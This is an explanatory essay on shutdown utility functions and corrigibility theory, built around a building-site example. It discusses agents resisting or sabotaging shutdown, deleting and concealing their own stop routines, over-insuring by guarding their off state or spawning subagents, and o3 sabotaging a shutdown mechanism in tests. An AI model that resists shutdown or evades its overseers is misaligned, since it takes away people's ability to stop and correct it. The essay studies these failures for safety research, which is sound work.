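# What a shutdown utility function should tell an AI agent to do after the stop signal

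## What is a shutdown utility function, and what was it meant to solve?

A shutdown utility function is an objective that an AI agent follows once authorised people have told it to stop. The idea comes from theoretical work of the mid-2010s on agents capable enough to interfere with their own off-switches. Researchers proposed giving such an agent two objectives, one for its ordinary work and another for after the stop signal. Once told to stop, the agent would then try to end its activity safely.

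### Why an agent might resist a stop

A utility function gives every outcome a number. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the number of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Writers often say that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, meaning only that it comes higher in this ranking.

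Suppose a robot's utility function gives 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches the robot off on the way. Going straight for the coffee is then worth 0.9. If the robot can disable its off-switch first, with a 1% chance that the café closes in the meantime, that plan is worth 0.99. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function contains no term for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a book quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell thought the same would hold for curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi, and more or less any other definite objective.

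How widely the argument applies is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on may help an agent with one goal without helping with everything it values taken together. An agent that cares what people want could also take an urgent stop request as evidence that continuing would end badly, and stop for that reason.

This seems right, but it assumes that the agent has roughly the right concern for people. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which framed most later discussion, had already described an agent with roughly the wrong one. Its programmers tell it to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect that they can always signal their own dissatisfaction if something goes wrong. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy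 people better, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

Agents built on current models mostly stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) let seven models check that a shutdown request was genuine, and their overall non-compliance rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three sets of tasks.

### From a shutdown routine to a shutdown objective

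The most obvious remedy is a routine that halts the agent when the button is pressed. This works for simple agents, and Soares and colleagues call it straightforward. Problems arise when an agent can read and rewrite its own code.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for ways to make paperclips. Suppose its programmers add a routine that suspends it to disk, which means saving its state and halting. The program still searches for whatever plan yields the most paperclips. If its model of the world is good enough to cover the program itself, the model predicts that the routine will one day cut production short. Deleting the routine is then one more plan that yields more paperclips, and hiding the deletion from the programmers may be part of that plan. Arbital calls such code "reflectively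 inconsistent", meaning that the code pursues a goal that different code would serve better, so the agent changes it when it gets the chance.

Programmers might next try adding penalties for deceiving people, blocking the button, or building new agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, because a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They consider any program that runs such a search dangerous, even if its programmers expect the search to find nothing. They compare the agent to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

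The alternative was to build the stop into the objective. The programmers write a utility function with two components, a "normal" one that applies if nobody has pressed the button and a "suspend" one that applies if somebody has. The hope was that a working shutdown routine would be useful to an agent with this compound function, because the routine brings about what scores well after a press. According to Arbital, such an agent should write the routine itself if its code lacks one. Arbital describes the "suspend" component as halting current tasks with as little further impact as possible and then going quiet, "or however you would want the AI to behave" after the press, which leaves much of the behavior unspecified.

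### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, turned this idea into a small formal model as part of their work on corrigibility. They define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses the narrower term "shutdownable" for an agent that shuts down when people want it to, regardless of how it handles repairs or modification. Soares and colleagues chose shutdown as their example because it is a blunt form of correction and easy to formalise. They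 say they did not expect to use these methods to attach literal buttons to real agents.

The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁, from a finite set A₁.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which tells it what they did.
3. The agent takes a final action, a₂, from a finite set A₂.

The first action can change the odds of a press. Deceiving the programmers, jamming the button and building a second machine could all be first actions, and the model writes p(o; a₁) for the probability of observation o after first action a₁. A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent plans backwards. For every combination of a₁ and o it works out which final action would score best, and calls that A₂(a₁, o). It then chooses the first action with the highest value of

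Σₒ p(o; a₁) × U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)),

which is the expected utility of the first action, given that the agent will act as well as it can afterwards.

Two utility functions go into U. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at stating their own goals. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button at all. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single U that meets five requirements, which the paper calls desiderata. In plain words:

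1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent them from pressing it.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

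The simplest combination scores a sequence by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does.

### The toy shutdown utility function

For U_S itself, Soares and colleagues begin with a function that has only two values. Where Pr stands for the observation that someone has pressed the button,

U_S(a₁, Pr, a₂) = c_high if Sh(a₂), and c_low otherwise,

with c_high greater than c_low. Sh is a predicate, a test that a final action either passes or fails. It picks out the final actions that "constitute a shutdown". After a press the agent compares its final actions, finds that those passing the test earn c_high and the rest earn c_low, and takes one that passes.

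The shutdown utility function rewards actions that count as shutting down under Sh, but the paper does not define Sh. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have already done so, and they require only that at least one available action qualifies. This is easy in the model, where A₂ is a finite set of labelled options and someone could mark the ones that count. An agent in the real world has no such list. Its "final action" is everything it does from the stop signal onwards, which might include several hours of winding down machinery, and somebody has to decide which of these courses of action count as shutting down.

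The toy function also does not account for the agent's first action. Since Sh depends only on a₂, an agent that started a second program and then powered itself off would receive c_high while the second program kept running. Soares and colleagues recognize this and drop the simplification later in the paper. They write that once an agent can build successors, the value of U_S must also depend on the first action, for instance on whether the agent constructed a successor that nobody can shut down. But they do not replace the toy function with a better one. From then on they treat U_S as an arbitrary function that rewards shutdown, and their analysis does not require them to specify it further.

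### Two problems, one of them mostly left alone

The analysis does examine how U_N and U_S interact. Taken alone, U_S ranks the final actions in the same order whether c_high is 2 or 50, but the size of c_high relative to U_N affects whether the agent has a reason to prevent or cause a button press. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from U_N if nobody presses the button. If c_high is 2, a press loses the agent 8 units, so it has a reason to prevent one. If c_high is 50, a press gains it 40 units, so it has a reason to cause one, and if it cannot reach the button it might deliberately do harm so that the alarmed programmers press it. In the toy model, setting c_high equal to the most that U_N can offer removes both incentives. This balance is much harder to keep in more complex settings, which the paper addresses in its theorems and its discussion of a technique called utility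 indifference.

The switch problem, as Arbital calls it, is how to join the agent's normal utility function to a shutdown utility function (U_S) without giving the agent a reason to prevent or cause the stop signal. Arbital says that this problem "assumes a satisfactory shutdown utility function". The specification problem is to work out what would make one satisfactory. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, likewise separates finding a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk" from building an agent that will switch to it without trying to control the button. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, the article that gives the objective its name, says that a safe switch and a sound U_S would together make a safe shutdown button. Neither is much use alone, because a perfect switch would still move the agent to a bad objective if U_S were bad, and an agent with a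 faulty switch may never let anyone activate U_S, however good it is.

Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a specification for U_S, which leaves out half of the problem. They acknowledge this in a footnote, writing "This assumption is unrealistic", and add that defining safe shutdown behaviour is a difficult problem in its own right. They return to it in a paragraph near the end, where they raise some awkward questions about an agent that receives the signal halfway through constructing a building.

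Most later work kept the assumption. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) takes both utility functions from the 2015 set-up as given, while acknowledging that nobody knows how to construct either and that the shutdown one "definitely needs to work". In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth supposes that the objective after the signal would have the AI shut down itself, its tools and its offspring, but calls that part "flavor text for current purposes". Thornley's 2024 model ends when the agent shuts down, immediately after the button is pressed. His follow-up, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown, which again concerns resistance to shutdown. In Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), shutdown is an action called OFF that always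 leads to a null state, where the reward is zero from then on. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that accept shutdown commands, but leaves it to the designer's base goal to require that shutdown do no harm.

Modeling shutdown as an end point with a utility attached is reasonable for studying whether an agent will try to cause or prevent a press of its button, because that depends on how the agent values what follows a press. Arbital calls the switch problem "crisp", which probably explains some of its appeal. The drawback of this model is that the results describe agents for which stopping is a single act with no aftermath.

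A few authors have examined the specification problem in more detail. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the AI "and any subagents" has shut down. In their model, an agent can decide to obey and still fail because programs it set up earlier do not obey. Conitzer, who explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", and admits that these words raise the usual difficulties of specifying anything precisely to an AI.

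Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, considers penalising an agent for every subagent that cannot be stopped, and finds that the penalty needs nearly loophole-free definitions of "stopped" and of a subagent "originally created by the agent". He also describes a hobby club that an agent has founded and subsidises, where people enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. When the stop button is pressed, the agent will probably end the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it also has the right to disband the club, and suggests that the human concept of property rights might be a starting point for an answer.

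## Why was the objective called an open problem, when "do nothing" sounds so simple?

For some agents the shutdown objective is easy to state. Soares and colleagues imagine a program that runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world. It can save its state to disk and turn off the power. They then ask what an agent that has begun to put up a building should do. It could immediately stop controlling its heavy machinery, which might endanger people nearby, or take down everything it has started, which would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. They leave the question unanswered and conclude that there is "some question about exactly which behaviors should be incentivized".

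Taking the building down would also leave the agent in charge of the machines for the rest of the week, even though people presumably press the button because something about the agent worries them. Telling the agent to clear away anything dangerous before it stops doesn't help much either. Soares and colleagues think that any such policy invites what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", an outcome that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that must leave no solvents on the site could pour them into the nearest river.

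A more detailed version of the building site makes it easier to compare proposals. Suppose the agent manages the construction of a small office block. When the stop signal comes, a crane it controls directly is holding a steel beam above the second floor. Five other machines (two excavators, a roller, a goods lift and a concrete pump) each have their own computer running software the agent wrote. The pump has filled half of a floor slab. Tomorrow morning, a lorry will deliver more steel that the agent ordered last week. The people who sent the signal want the agent off and nobody hurt, and they would rather not lose the slab.

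A programmer could turn "do nothing" into an instruction for this agent in several ways, and each goes wrong somewhere on the site.

### Giving every outcome the same score

Perhaps the most literal version is a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. An agent with no preferences, one might think, has no reason to act. In the toy function from 2015 this amounts to setting c_high equal to c_low, so that

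U_S(a₁, Pr, a₂) = c for every a₁ and every a₂.

The agent must take the final action with the highest score. The equal-utility function gives every final action the same score, so the agent may lower the beam, hold it, or drop it on the roller. It may also stand still, but has no reason to prefer that. Arbital rejects the function because the theory leaves the agent's behaviour undefined.

When options tie, a real program's choice depends on details that its designers probably never regarded as part of the objective. It might take the first option on a list, repeat its last output or choose at random, and a crane that receives random commands will keep moving. According to Arbital, the agent's internal systems would likely continue "under their own inertia", and the result could well be both coherent and harmful.

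It is easy to overlook that the agent's parts have to stop together. An agent that builds office blocks has presumably divided the job into parts, such as ordering steel and scheduling the pump, with a routine for each. Those routines needn't halt just because the top-level objective now values every outcome equally, so the agent might go on building, and do it fairly competently.

Designers could also create a flat objective by accident. *Low impact*, the article under which Arbital files the shutdown objective, discusses an agent that loses points for every variable it affects. If the agent has only a crude model of the site, lowering the beam affects the beam and a few people nearby, and different actions get different penalties. In an accurate physical model, every action affects everything, because even a switching transistor moves electrons, which pull very slightly on atoms across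 the galaxy. All actions then get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which one the agent chooses. If the penalty was the whole objective, every action ties. *Low impact* warns that this could happen after testing, once the agent has learned better physics, so an agent that was safe in training would be unsafe in use.

### Rewarding an output labelled "nothing"

The designers could instead pick one output, call it the null action and score it above every other output, which removes the tie. If the agent's output is a row of numbers, the natural choice is a row of zeros.

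The effect of the zeros depends on how the crane's controller interprets them. If it treats the numbers as speeds, zero holds the beam where it is. If it treats them as motor force, zero may let the beam fall unless a brake catches it. The five other machines run on their own software and may not receive the numbers at all. An agent that keeps producing zeros also has to stay switched on, which isn't what people asked for. Careful designers can avoid some of these problems, but they have to choose an output that is harmless in whatever situation the signal arrives, and one that is safe for an empty crane may not be safe for a loaded one.

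Many different physical events also fit the description "all zeros", which specifies only a row of numbers. The agent's processor can run hot or cool, its circuits can give off different patterns of radiation, and its status screen can change now or half a minute from now. If the objective contains any other term, however small, the agent will choose among these events by that term.

Suppose the null action earns 100 points and every other output earns 0, but a remnant of the building objective can add as much as 1 point for progress. Leaving the screen on "lift in progress" and blanking it both count as the null action. If the agent leaves the message up, the foreman may let the other machines finish their work, and the remnant adds 0.4. If it blanks the screen, he will probably stop them, and the remnant adds only 0.1. The agent therefore leaves the message up, because that earns 100.4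 points instead of 100.1.

Search processes do find physical effects that their designers never considered. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby personal computers.

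The agent probably can't use most stray effects, such as a slightly warmer processor, to steer the world, because neither it nor anyone else can predict what they will do. If it can't tell which pattern of heat leads to which result, it has no reason to prefer one pattern to another. This doesn't apply to effects that work through people, such as the message on the screen, and a more knowledgeable agent will find fewer effects unpredictable. Designers could add the screen to their definition of the null action, then the timing of messages, then the noise of the fans, but it's hard to say where the list would end. If they remove every other term from the objective, the agent stops steering, but the physical versions of the null action all score the same, so its choice among them is undefined again.

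For an agent running a building site, the wiring is probably the greater danger. Stray radiation matters more for a system sealed off from the world, because it might be the only channel the system has left.

### Cutting the power, or sending no new commands

Someone could ignore the agent's outputs and cut the power to its computer. This would satisfy the usual model of a stop button, which ends once the agent is off and is the kind Thornley uses.

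A power cut stops only what runs on the agent's own hardware, and by the time of the signal much of what the agent has set going runs elsewhere. On the site, the beam is still in the air. Many hoists have brakes that clamp when power or control fails, so it may well stay there, but only because someone designed the brake to do that, and somebody still has to get the beam down. The excavators have their own computers and keep digging, and the lorry still arrives in the morning. If the pump stops, the half-finished slab starts to set, and concrete poured later will bond badly to it. If the pump keeps running, it may overfill the slab with no one watching the level.

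A milder instruction would leave the computer on and have the agent send no new commands. But its earlier commands would stay in force. If the agent told the crane a minute ago to raise the beam to the third floor, the beam keeps rising. If it told the pump to run until further notice, the pump keeps running.

Other machines respond to silence in the opposite way. For example, a controller can be programmed to halt if it doesn't receive a message every second. So the effect of sending nothing depends on the receiving program, and on this site the agent wrote five of those programs. Soares and colleagues use a similar example, a construction project on which the agent writes the software for all the heavy machinery. The agent might be able to design that software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how its programmers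 combined its two objectives.

### What "safely interruptible" agents assume

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper that received a good deal of press attention, studied how interruptions affect what reinforcement learning agents learn. These agents adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. The paper was written by Orseau and Armstrong, who also co-authored the 2015 paper on corrigibility. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Because a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average, the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. A robot could learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

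Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's behaviour, so that the agent doesn't learn to treat it as part of the task. Their scheme has three components:

- The initiation function, I, determines from the history so far whether to interrupt. An operator's signal could trigger it, or the edge of a cliff.
- The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the interruption takes effect.
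- The interruption policy, π_INT, supplies the agent's actions while the interruption lasts.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action a after history h becomes

θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h).

When θ × I(h) equals 1, the agent does what the interruption policy prescribes, so the remaining question is what it learns from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still eventually learns to act well on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. Q-learning rates a situation by the best action available in the next one, so a forced action doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa, another algorithm, uses the action the agent took, forced or not, so it needs a small modification.

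The limit θ is needed because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. θ rises towards 1 as the agent learns, so early presses of the button may have no effect. For an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, Orseau and Armstrong set θ at 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps. With natural logarithms, that is only about 93% after a million steps. They leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantees.

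For a shutdown objective, most of the difficulty is in choosing π_INT, the interruption policy. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that it might make a robot step away from the cliff or immediately stop all motion, but they leave the choice to the designers. An agent meets their definition only if it learns well under any interruption policy, including one that opens the crane's hook, so the definition doesn't require the policy to be harmless. The word "safely" refers to how interruptions affect the agent's learning, not to the safety of the people under the beam.

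The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time, so that no mistake is permanent. In practice some mistakes are permanent, because concrete sets and people don't always recover from injuries. The result for the idealised agent doesn't need this assumption, but it compares the agent with an optimal one that starts from the same history. That history includes any damage an interruption has already done, so the damage doesn't count against the agent.

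None of this is a flaw in a paper about learning. A small warehouse robot can freeze almost anywhere without hurting anybody, and somebody can pick it up. At the end of the paper, Orseau and Armstrong consider scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause every night at 2 a.m., which the agent should prepare for to minimise disruption to its current tasks. They write that this "may require a completely different solution". The building-site agent's case is even harder, because it gets no notice and nobody intends to switch it back on.

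Arbital complains that the media presented the paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem, which, as far as Arbital knows, its authors never claimed. Arbital's example is a button that makes the agent output zeros for three rounds, a null action of the kind that might drop the beam. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky points out that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with an agent that sees one coming and has reasons to avoid it. That objection concerns the switch problem, and even a complete answer to it would leave open what π_INT should do with a loaded crane.

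### What a good shutdown objective would have to do

Arbital describes the shutdown objective as "deceptively trivial" and sets some conditions for a solution. The objective must produce "just switch yourself off and do nothing else" behaviour in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if its programmers had given it a paperclip objective instead. The paperclip comparison excludes rocks and broken computers, which would trivially meet a condition that required only harmless inactivity.

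In effect, the designers have to keep a capable planner, replace only its utility function, and get an agent that stops because stopping scores best. Cutting the power doesn't meet this condition, because it makes the building-site agent inert whatever its objective is. That may be what people need in an emergency, but it doesn't show that the objective is good.

The objective Arbital describes should also be "omni-safe", meaning that the agent shuts down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome in a single action. Yudkowsky gives the reasoning in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, where he says designers should imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the result would be bad, only ignorance and weakness were keeping the program harmless, and Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write such a program when they could write a different one.

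A function that assigns equal utility to every outcome gives an agent no reason to prefer sitting still to flattening a city. Rewarding the null action rules out some disasters, but an agent that can bring about any outcome can still choose among all those compatible with a series of null actions. Even an objective of staying off can fail. Arbital mentions an agent that creates a subagent to convert all the matter in the universe into protection against the agent's accidental reactivation.

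No real agent is omnipotent, so an objective that fails this test might be good enough for an agent that can act only within one site. But the objective doesn't include that limit. If the owners later connect the agent to their other sites or give it a better planner, it may become able to exploit a flaw that it couldn't before. The test is strict, but it lets designers judge an objective without first guessing what the agent will never be able to do.

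The problem looks trivial partly because most machines are built with a resting state. A drill stops when its user releases the trigger. People also interpret orders sensibly. A crane operator who hears "stop" doesn't open the hook or climb down and go home, although both are ways to stop working. A maximising agent has neither a resting state nor this habit of interpretation unless somebody supplies them. It takes whatever action ranks highest, so its designers have to make harmless stopping rank above every other action. Arbital therefore describes the problem as finding a utility function that identifies harmless behaviour, since the equal-utility function doesn't identify any behaviour at all.

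Another reason may be that Arbital treats shutdown as a special case of low impact, the open problem of getting an AI to carry out a task with as few side effects as possible. *Low impact* gives the example of an agent that has to paint all cars pink. People should be free to notice that their cars are pink, but the paint shouldn't contain tiny machines that copy themselves and spread. Sorting acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones seems to require some knowledge of what people care about, and a simple measure of impact was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. An agent that only has to shut down has no task, so it might seem to have no acceptable consequences to sort out.

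Lowering the beam on the building site changes the world, and people want that change. *Low impact* raises a similar point about an agent that shuts down a nuclear plant. Its owners would want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, not just to keep the consequences of the shutdown typical in size. How much care to take depends on how bad a release would be, which a neutral count of changes doesn't measure.

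Arbital's conditions seem to conflict here. An agent that does nothing except switch itself off leaves the beam hanging, but lowering the beam first would count as doing something else. Arbital describes a separate and better objective, an "abort utility function", which would also wind up the agent's earlier plans safely. It says this would probably be harder and recommends solving plain shutdown first. That order makes sense for a program on a single computer with nothing under way. For a crane in mid-lift, an objective that doesn't include winding up earlier plans safely probably wouldn't count as harmless.

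## Can the agent simply be told to switch itself off?

Plain shutdown, which Arbital recommends solving first, suggests an obvious objective. It gives the agent credit for being off and for nothing else:

U_S = 1 if the agent goes off soon after the stop signal and stays off, and 0 otherwise.

Under this suspend objective, a plan's expected utility is the probability that it leaves the agent off, so a plan with a 99% chance of doing so is worth 0.99. Unlike the equal-utility function, the objective ranks some outcomes above others, and unlike a reward for outputting zeros, it doesn't require the agent to keep running.

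People who like this idea usually imagine that, besides saving its state and cutting the power, the program will keep its logs so that its owners can find out what went wrong and perhaps start a repaired version. The formula doesn't include keeping the logs. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. For example, suspending is right for a lone computer but not for a crane in mid-lift.

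Even on the lone computer, the formula doesn't reward the agent for keeping its logs. Somebody would need the saved state to restart the agent, so an agent that cares only about staying off would do better to erase it. Designers could add a term for intact logs, but that would give the agent a reason to protect the logs as well.

### Guarding the off state

Suppose the building-site agent can turn off its computer, with a 99% chance that it stays off. In the remaining cases somebody restarts it, perhaps an electrician who finds the server off and presses the power button. The agent could first put new locks on the server room, set up a program that deletes backups and install a machine at the door to turn electricians away. These guards would raise the chance of staying off to 99.99%.

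- Plain shutdown: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Guards, then shutdown: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.9999

The agent builds the guards. Neither sum includes the guards' effects on anyone else, so the plan is still worth 0.9999 if they injure the electrician or black out the neighbourhood. They also keep out the engineers who sent the stop signal and now want to inspect the machine.

Arbital's example of a subagent that uses up all the matter in the universe results from the same calculation carried much further. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why a modest goal doesn't prevent this. An AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink, and 0 otherwise, gets no higher score for a second pink car. But it prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so if using more energy always raises the chance slightly, it will use all the energy there is. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human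 Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full but keeps fetching water in case there is a leak.

Building guards isn't always the agent's best plan. The attempt might go wrong and leave the agent running for good, and with these numbers the guards are worth building only if the chance of that is slightly under 1% or lower. An agent with no network connection and no machines may have no better plan than cutting the power. The danger therefore grows with what the agent can do, and it exists only to the extent that the agent really maximises utility.

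### Time limits, thresholds and caps on effort

Designers could shorten the period over which the agent is scored. Suppose the agent earns 1 if it is off from one minute after the signal until midnight. If the 1% risk of a restart is spread evenly over a year, the risk for one evening is about 0.003%, so guards would barely raise the agent's expected score, and it has only a minute to arrange them. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest that goals with a date attached may be "particularly immune" to such over-insurance. They add that an agent unsure of the time might still over-insure. It could, for example, keep checking clocks.

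A time limit removes most of the reason for guards, but it leaves the agent with no preferences about what happens after midnight. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid setting a timer that restarts it at 12:01, and it has a reason to set one if any part of the building objective remains in its utility function.

A probability threshold is meant to let the agent stop improving a plan that is good enough. If any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is acceptable, plain shutdown qualifies, but so does shutdown with the guards, and nothing in the rule favours the plain plan. Arbital raises this objection to thresholds in general, and adds that an agent able to modify itself could replace itself with a maximiser, because a maximiser would also meet the threshold. Raising the threshold to 99.9% makes things worse, because plain shutdown no longer qualifies and only shutdown with the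 guards does.

A reader's comment under Arbital's article on the shutdown objective suggests instead requiring a chance above 99.999% that the agent performs a routine that switches the power off. This has an advantage. A later restart can't undo the fact that the routine ran, so the agent doesn't need to prevent one. But the commenter notes that the agent might copy itself somewhere else before it runs the routine.

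The designers might instead cap the effort, such as computing time or energy, that the agent may spend on shutting down. This prevents the agent from building guards itself, but it could still spend two seconds starting a second program that builds them. *Mild optimization* compares this to a very clever person who gets lazy and, with bounded effort, builds an AI to do the work. The cap would have to count the second program's effort too, so the designers would need to define which programs belong to the agent.

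A more promising idea in the same article is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the best outcomes, say the top 1%, rather than seeking the single best one. The outcomes are judged relative to what would follow a null action. Elaborate guard systems are rare among the ordinary outcomes on a building site, so a quantilizer would seldom choose one. According to Arbital, it would also be less likely than a threshold agent to build a stronger optimiser. It might suit shutdown rather well, since turning off a computer is an ordinary thing to do. But it needs a null action to start from, and it isn't clear which output that should be when a beam is in the air.

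### What has to be off

The formula also assumes everybody knows what "the agent" is. On the building site, the term could refer to several things, and what happens there depends on which one is meant.

"Itself" may refer to the process, the program now running on the site computer. The agent then satisfies the objective by ending that program, which leaves the rest of the site in the same state as a power cut would. One advantage of this narrow definition is that if the owners start a new process from the same files tomorrow, it is arguably a different process, so the old one had no reason to prevent the restart.

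The designers may worry that the same model could run elsewhere, and so include its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, in what the agent must switch off. Deleting the weights on the site computer destroys evidence that investigators would want. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the weights sit in the provider's data centres and serve thousands of other customers, so an agent that had to disable them would have to attack the provider.

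If all copies count, the agent has to look for them, starting with the backup at the contractor's head office. It can never be certain that it has found the last one, so the same uncertainty that gave it a reason to post guards also gives it a reason to keep searching forever. Goldstein and Robinson mention an extreme case that a reviewer suggested, in which the agent regards itself as identical with every copy or similar version. Such an agent might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of itself is off.

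Subagents are harder to leave out. As with the toy function, an agent can get full credit while a program it started keeps running, and Soares points out that it might leave such a child agent running as a hedge. Suppose the building-site agent is 99% sure that the stop signal is genuine. If it suspends itself and leaves a child to finish the offices, it gets full credit for being off if the signal is genuine, and some progress on the building if it isn't. Without the child, it would get the same credit if the signal is genuine and less if it isn't, so leaving a child running is worthwhile however small the agent's doubt is.

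Counting the software on the five machines as part of the agent closes that loophole and stops the excavators. But it also stops the pump with half a slab poured and the goods lift wherever it is, because the definition of "off" doesn't include waiting for a good moment to stop. Designers might also require the agent to ensure, whatever it takes, that anything it builds can be shut down. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could use up valuable resources "verifying and reverifying" this.

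Agents built from language models blur these categories further. A commenter under *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, an online draft of Goldstein and Robinson's paper, asks what it would mean for a swarm of calls to a model to shut "itself" off. A single call ends on its own within moments, but the software that issues the calls can run between them. The model may also be fine-tuning a successor at the time.

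The instruction could say "yourself" and leave the agent to interpret it, but the interpretation seems to depend on training and wording. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to identify with different things. Models that identified with their weights rejected deletion of those weights in 56% to 87% of responses. Models taught that they were their weights together with their tools, access and memory rejected it in 19% to 70%. The training text for the second group described the hardware and the host process as "peripheral, not you". An agent that took this literally might not regard ending its process as switching itself off.

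*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, discusses Palisade Research's tests of whether models resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said this was their only copy. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but it also allows that an agent's goals could be indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. An agent whose goal is "I am off" has no reason to switch off a copy, because the copy is a different agent.

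### The case that shutdown is easy to define

Goldstein and Robinson are much more hopeful. They propose building AIs whose only final goal, from the moment they start, is to be shut down. To get any work out of such an AI, its owners put obstacles between it and the off-switch. They might lock a shutdown button in a safe and give the AI access in return for completed tasks. If the AI becomes good enough at hacking to open the safe, it switches itself off.

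Goldstein and Robinson argue that to train a goal into an AI, designers have to put the goal into words and then write a reward function that matches the words. Nobody knows how to do this for human flourishing. They argue that shutdown is far easier to put into words, and that an AI that is off does no harm because it has stopped acting. They define shutdown as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold. The same goal would also work for an AI with any job, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips is little help with an AI that manages a business.

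Shutdown does seem much easier to define than human flourishing, but it can still be hard to define well enough. A computing threshold covers only the computers someone has included in it. If it covers only the site agent's own server, the excavators keep digging, but if it covers every computer on the site, the pump stops too.

Using rewards to train an agent to shut down can also fail. Goldstein and Robinson suggest rewarding the AI in training whenever it presses a shutdown button, but they admit that it may come to value pressing the button for its own sake. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could press it and stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure in an agent whose goal is to shut down. If the agent also gets credit for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting the credit. On the building site,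 an agent rewarded each time it lowered a load might raise the beam again just to lower it.

Goldstein and Robinson respond to the guard problem by arguing that shutdown is an exception to "entrenchment", their word for going to extremes to make sure of a goal. They expect entrenchment from an agent that maximises expected utility, never gives a possible event zero probability, and gets utility only from reaching its goal. The suspend objective produces such an agent. But an AI that has shut down can't do anything more, whereas one that has made its thousand paperclips can go on counting them. Nor can an AI that is still running wrongly believe that it has shut down. Descartes argued that anything that thinks can be certain that it exists, so an AI that is still thinking knows it isn't off, at least if "off" means that it no longer exists.

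This leaves precautions that the AI takes before it shuts down, and Goldstein and Robinson think drastic ones would defeat their purpose. If the AI tries to overpower people first, they may stop it from reaching its goal. A reasonable attempt to shut down immediately is more reliable.

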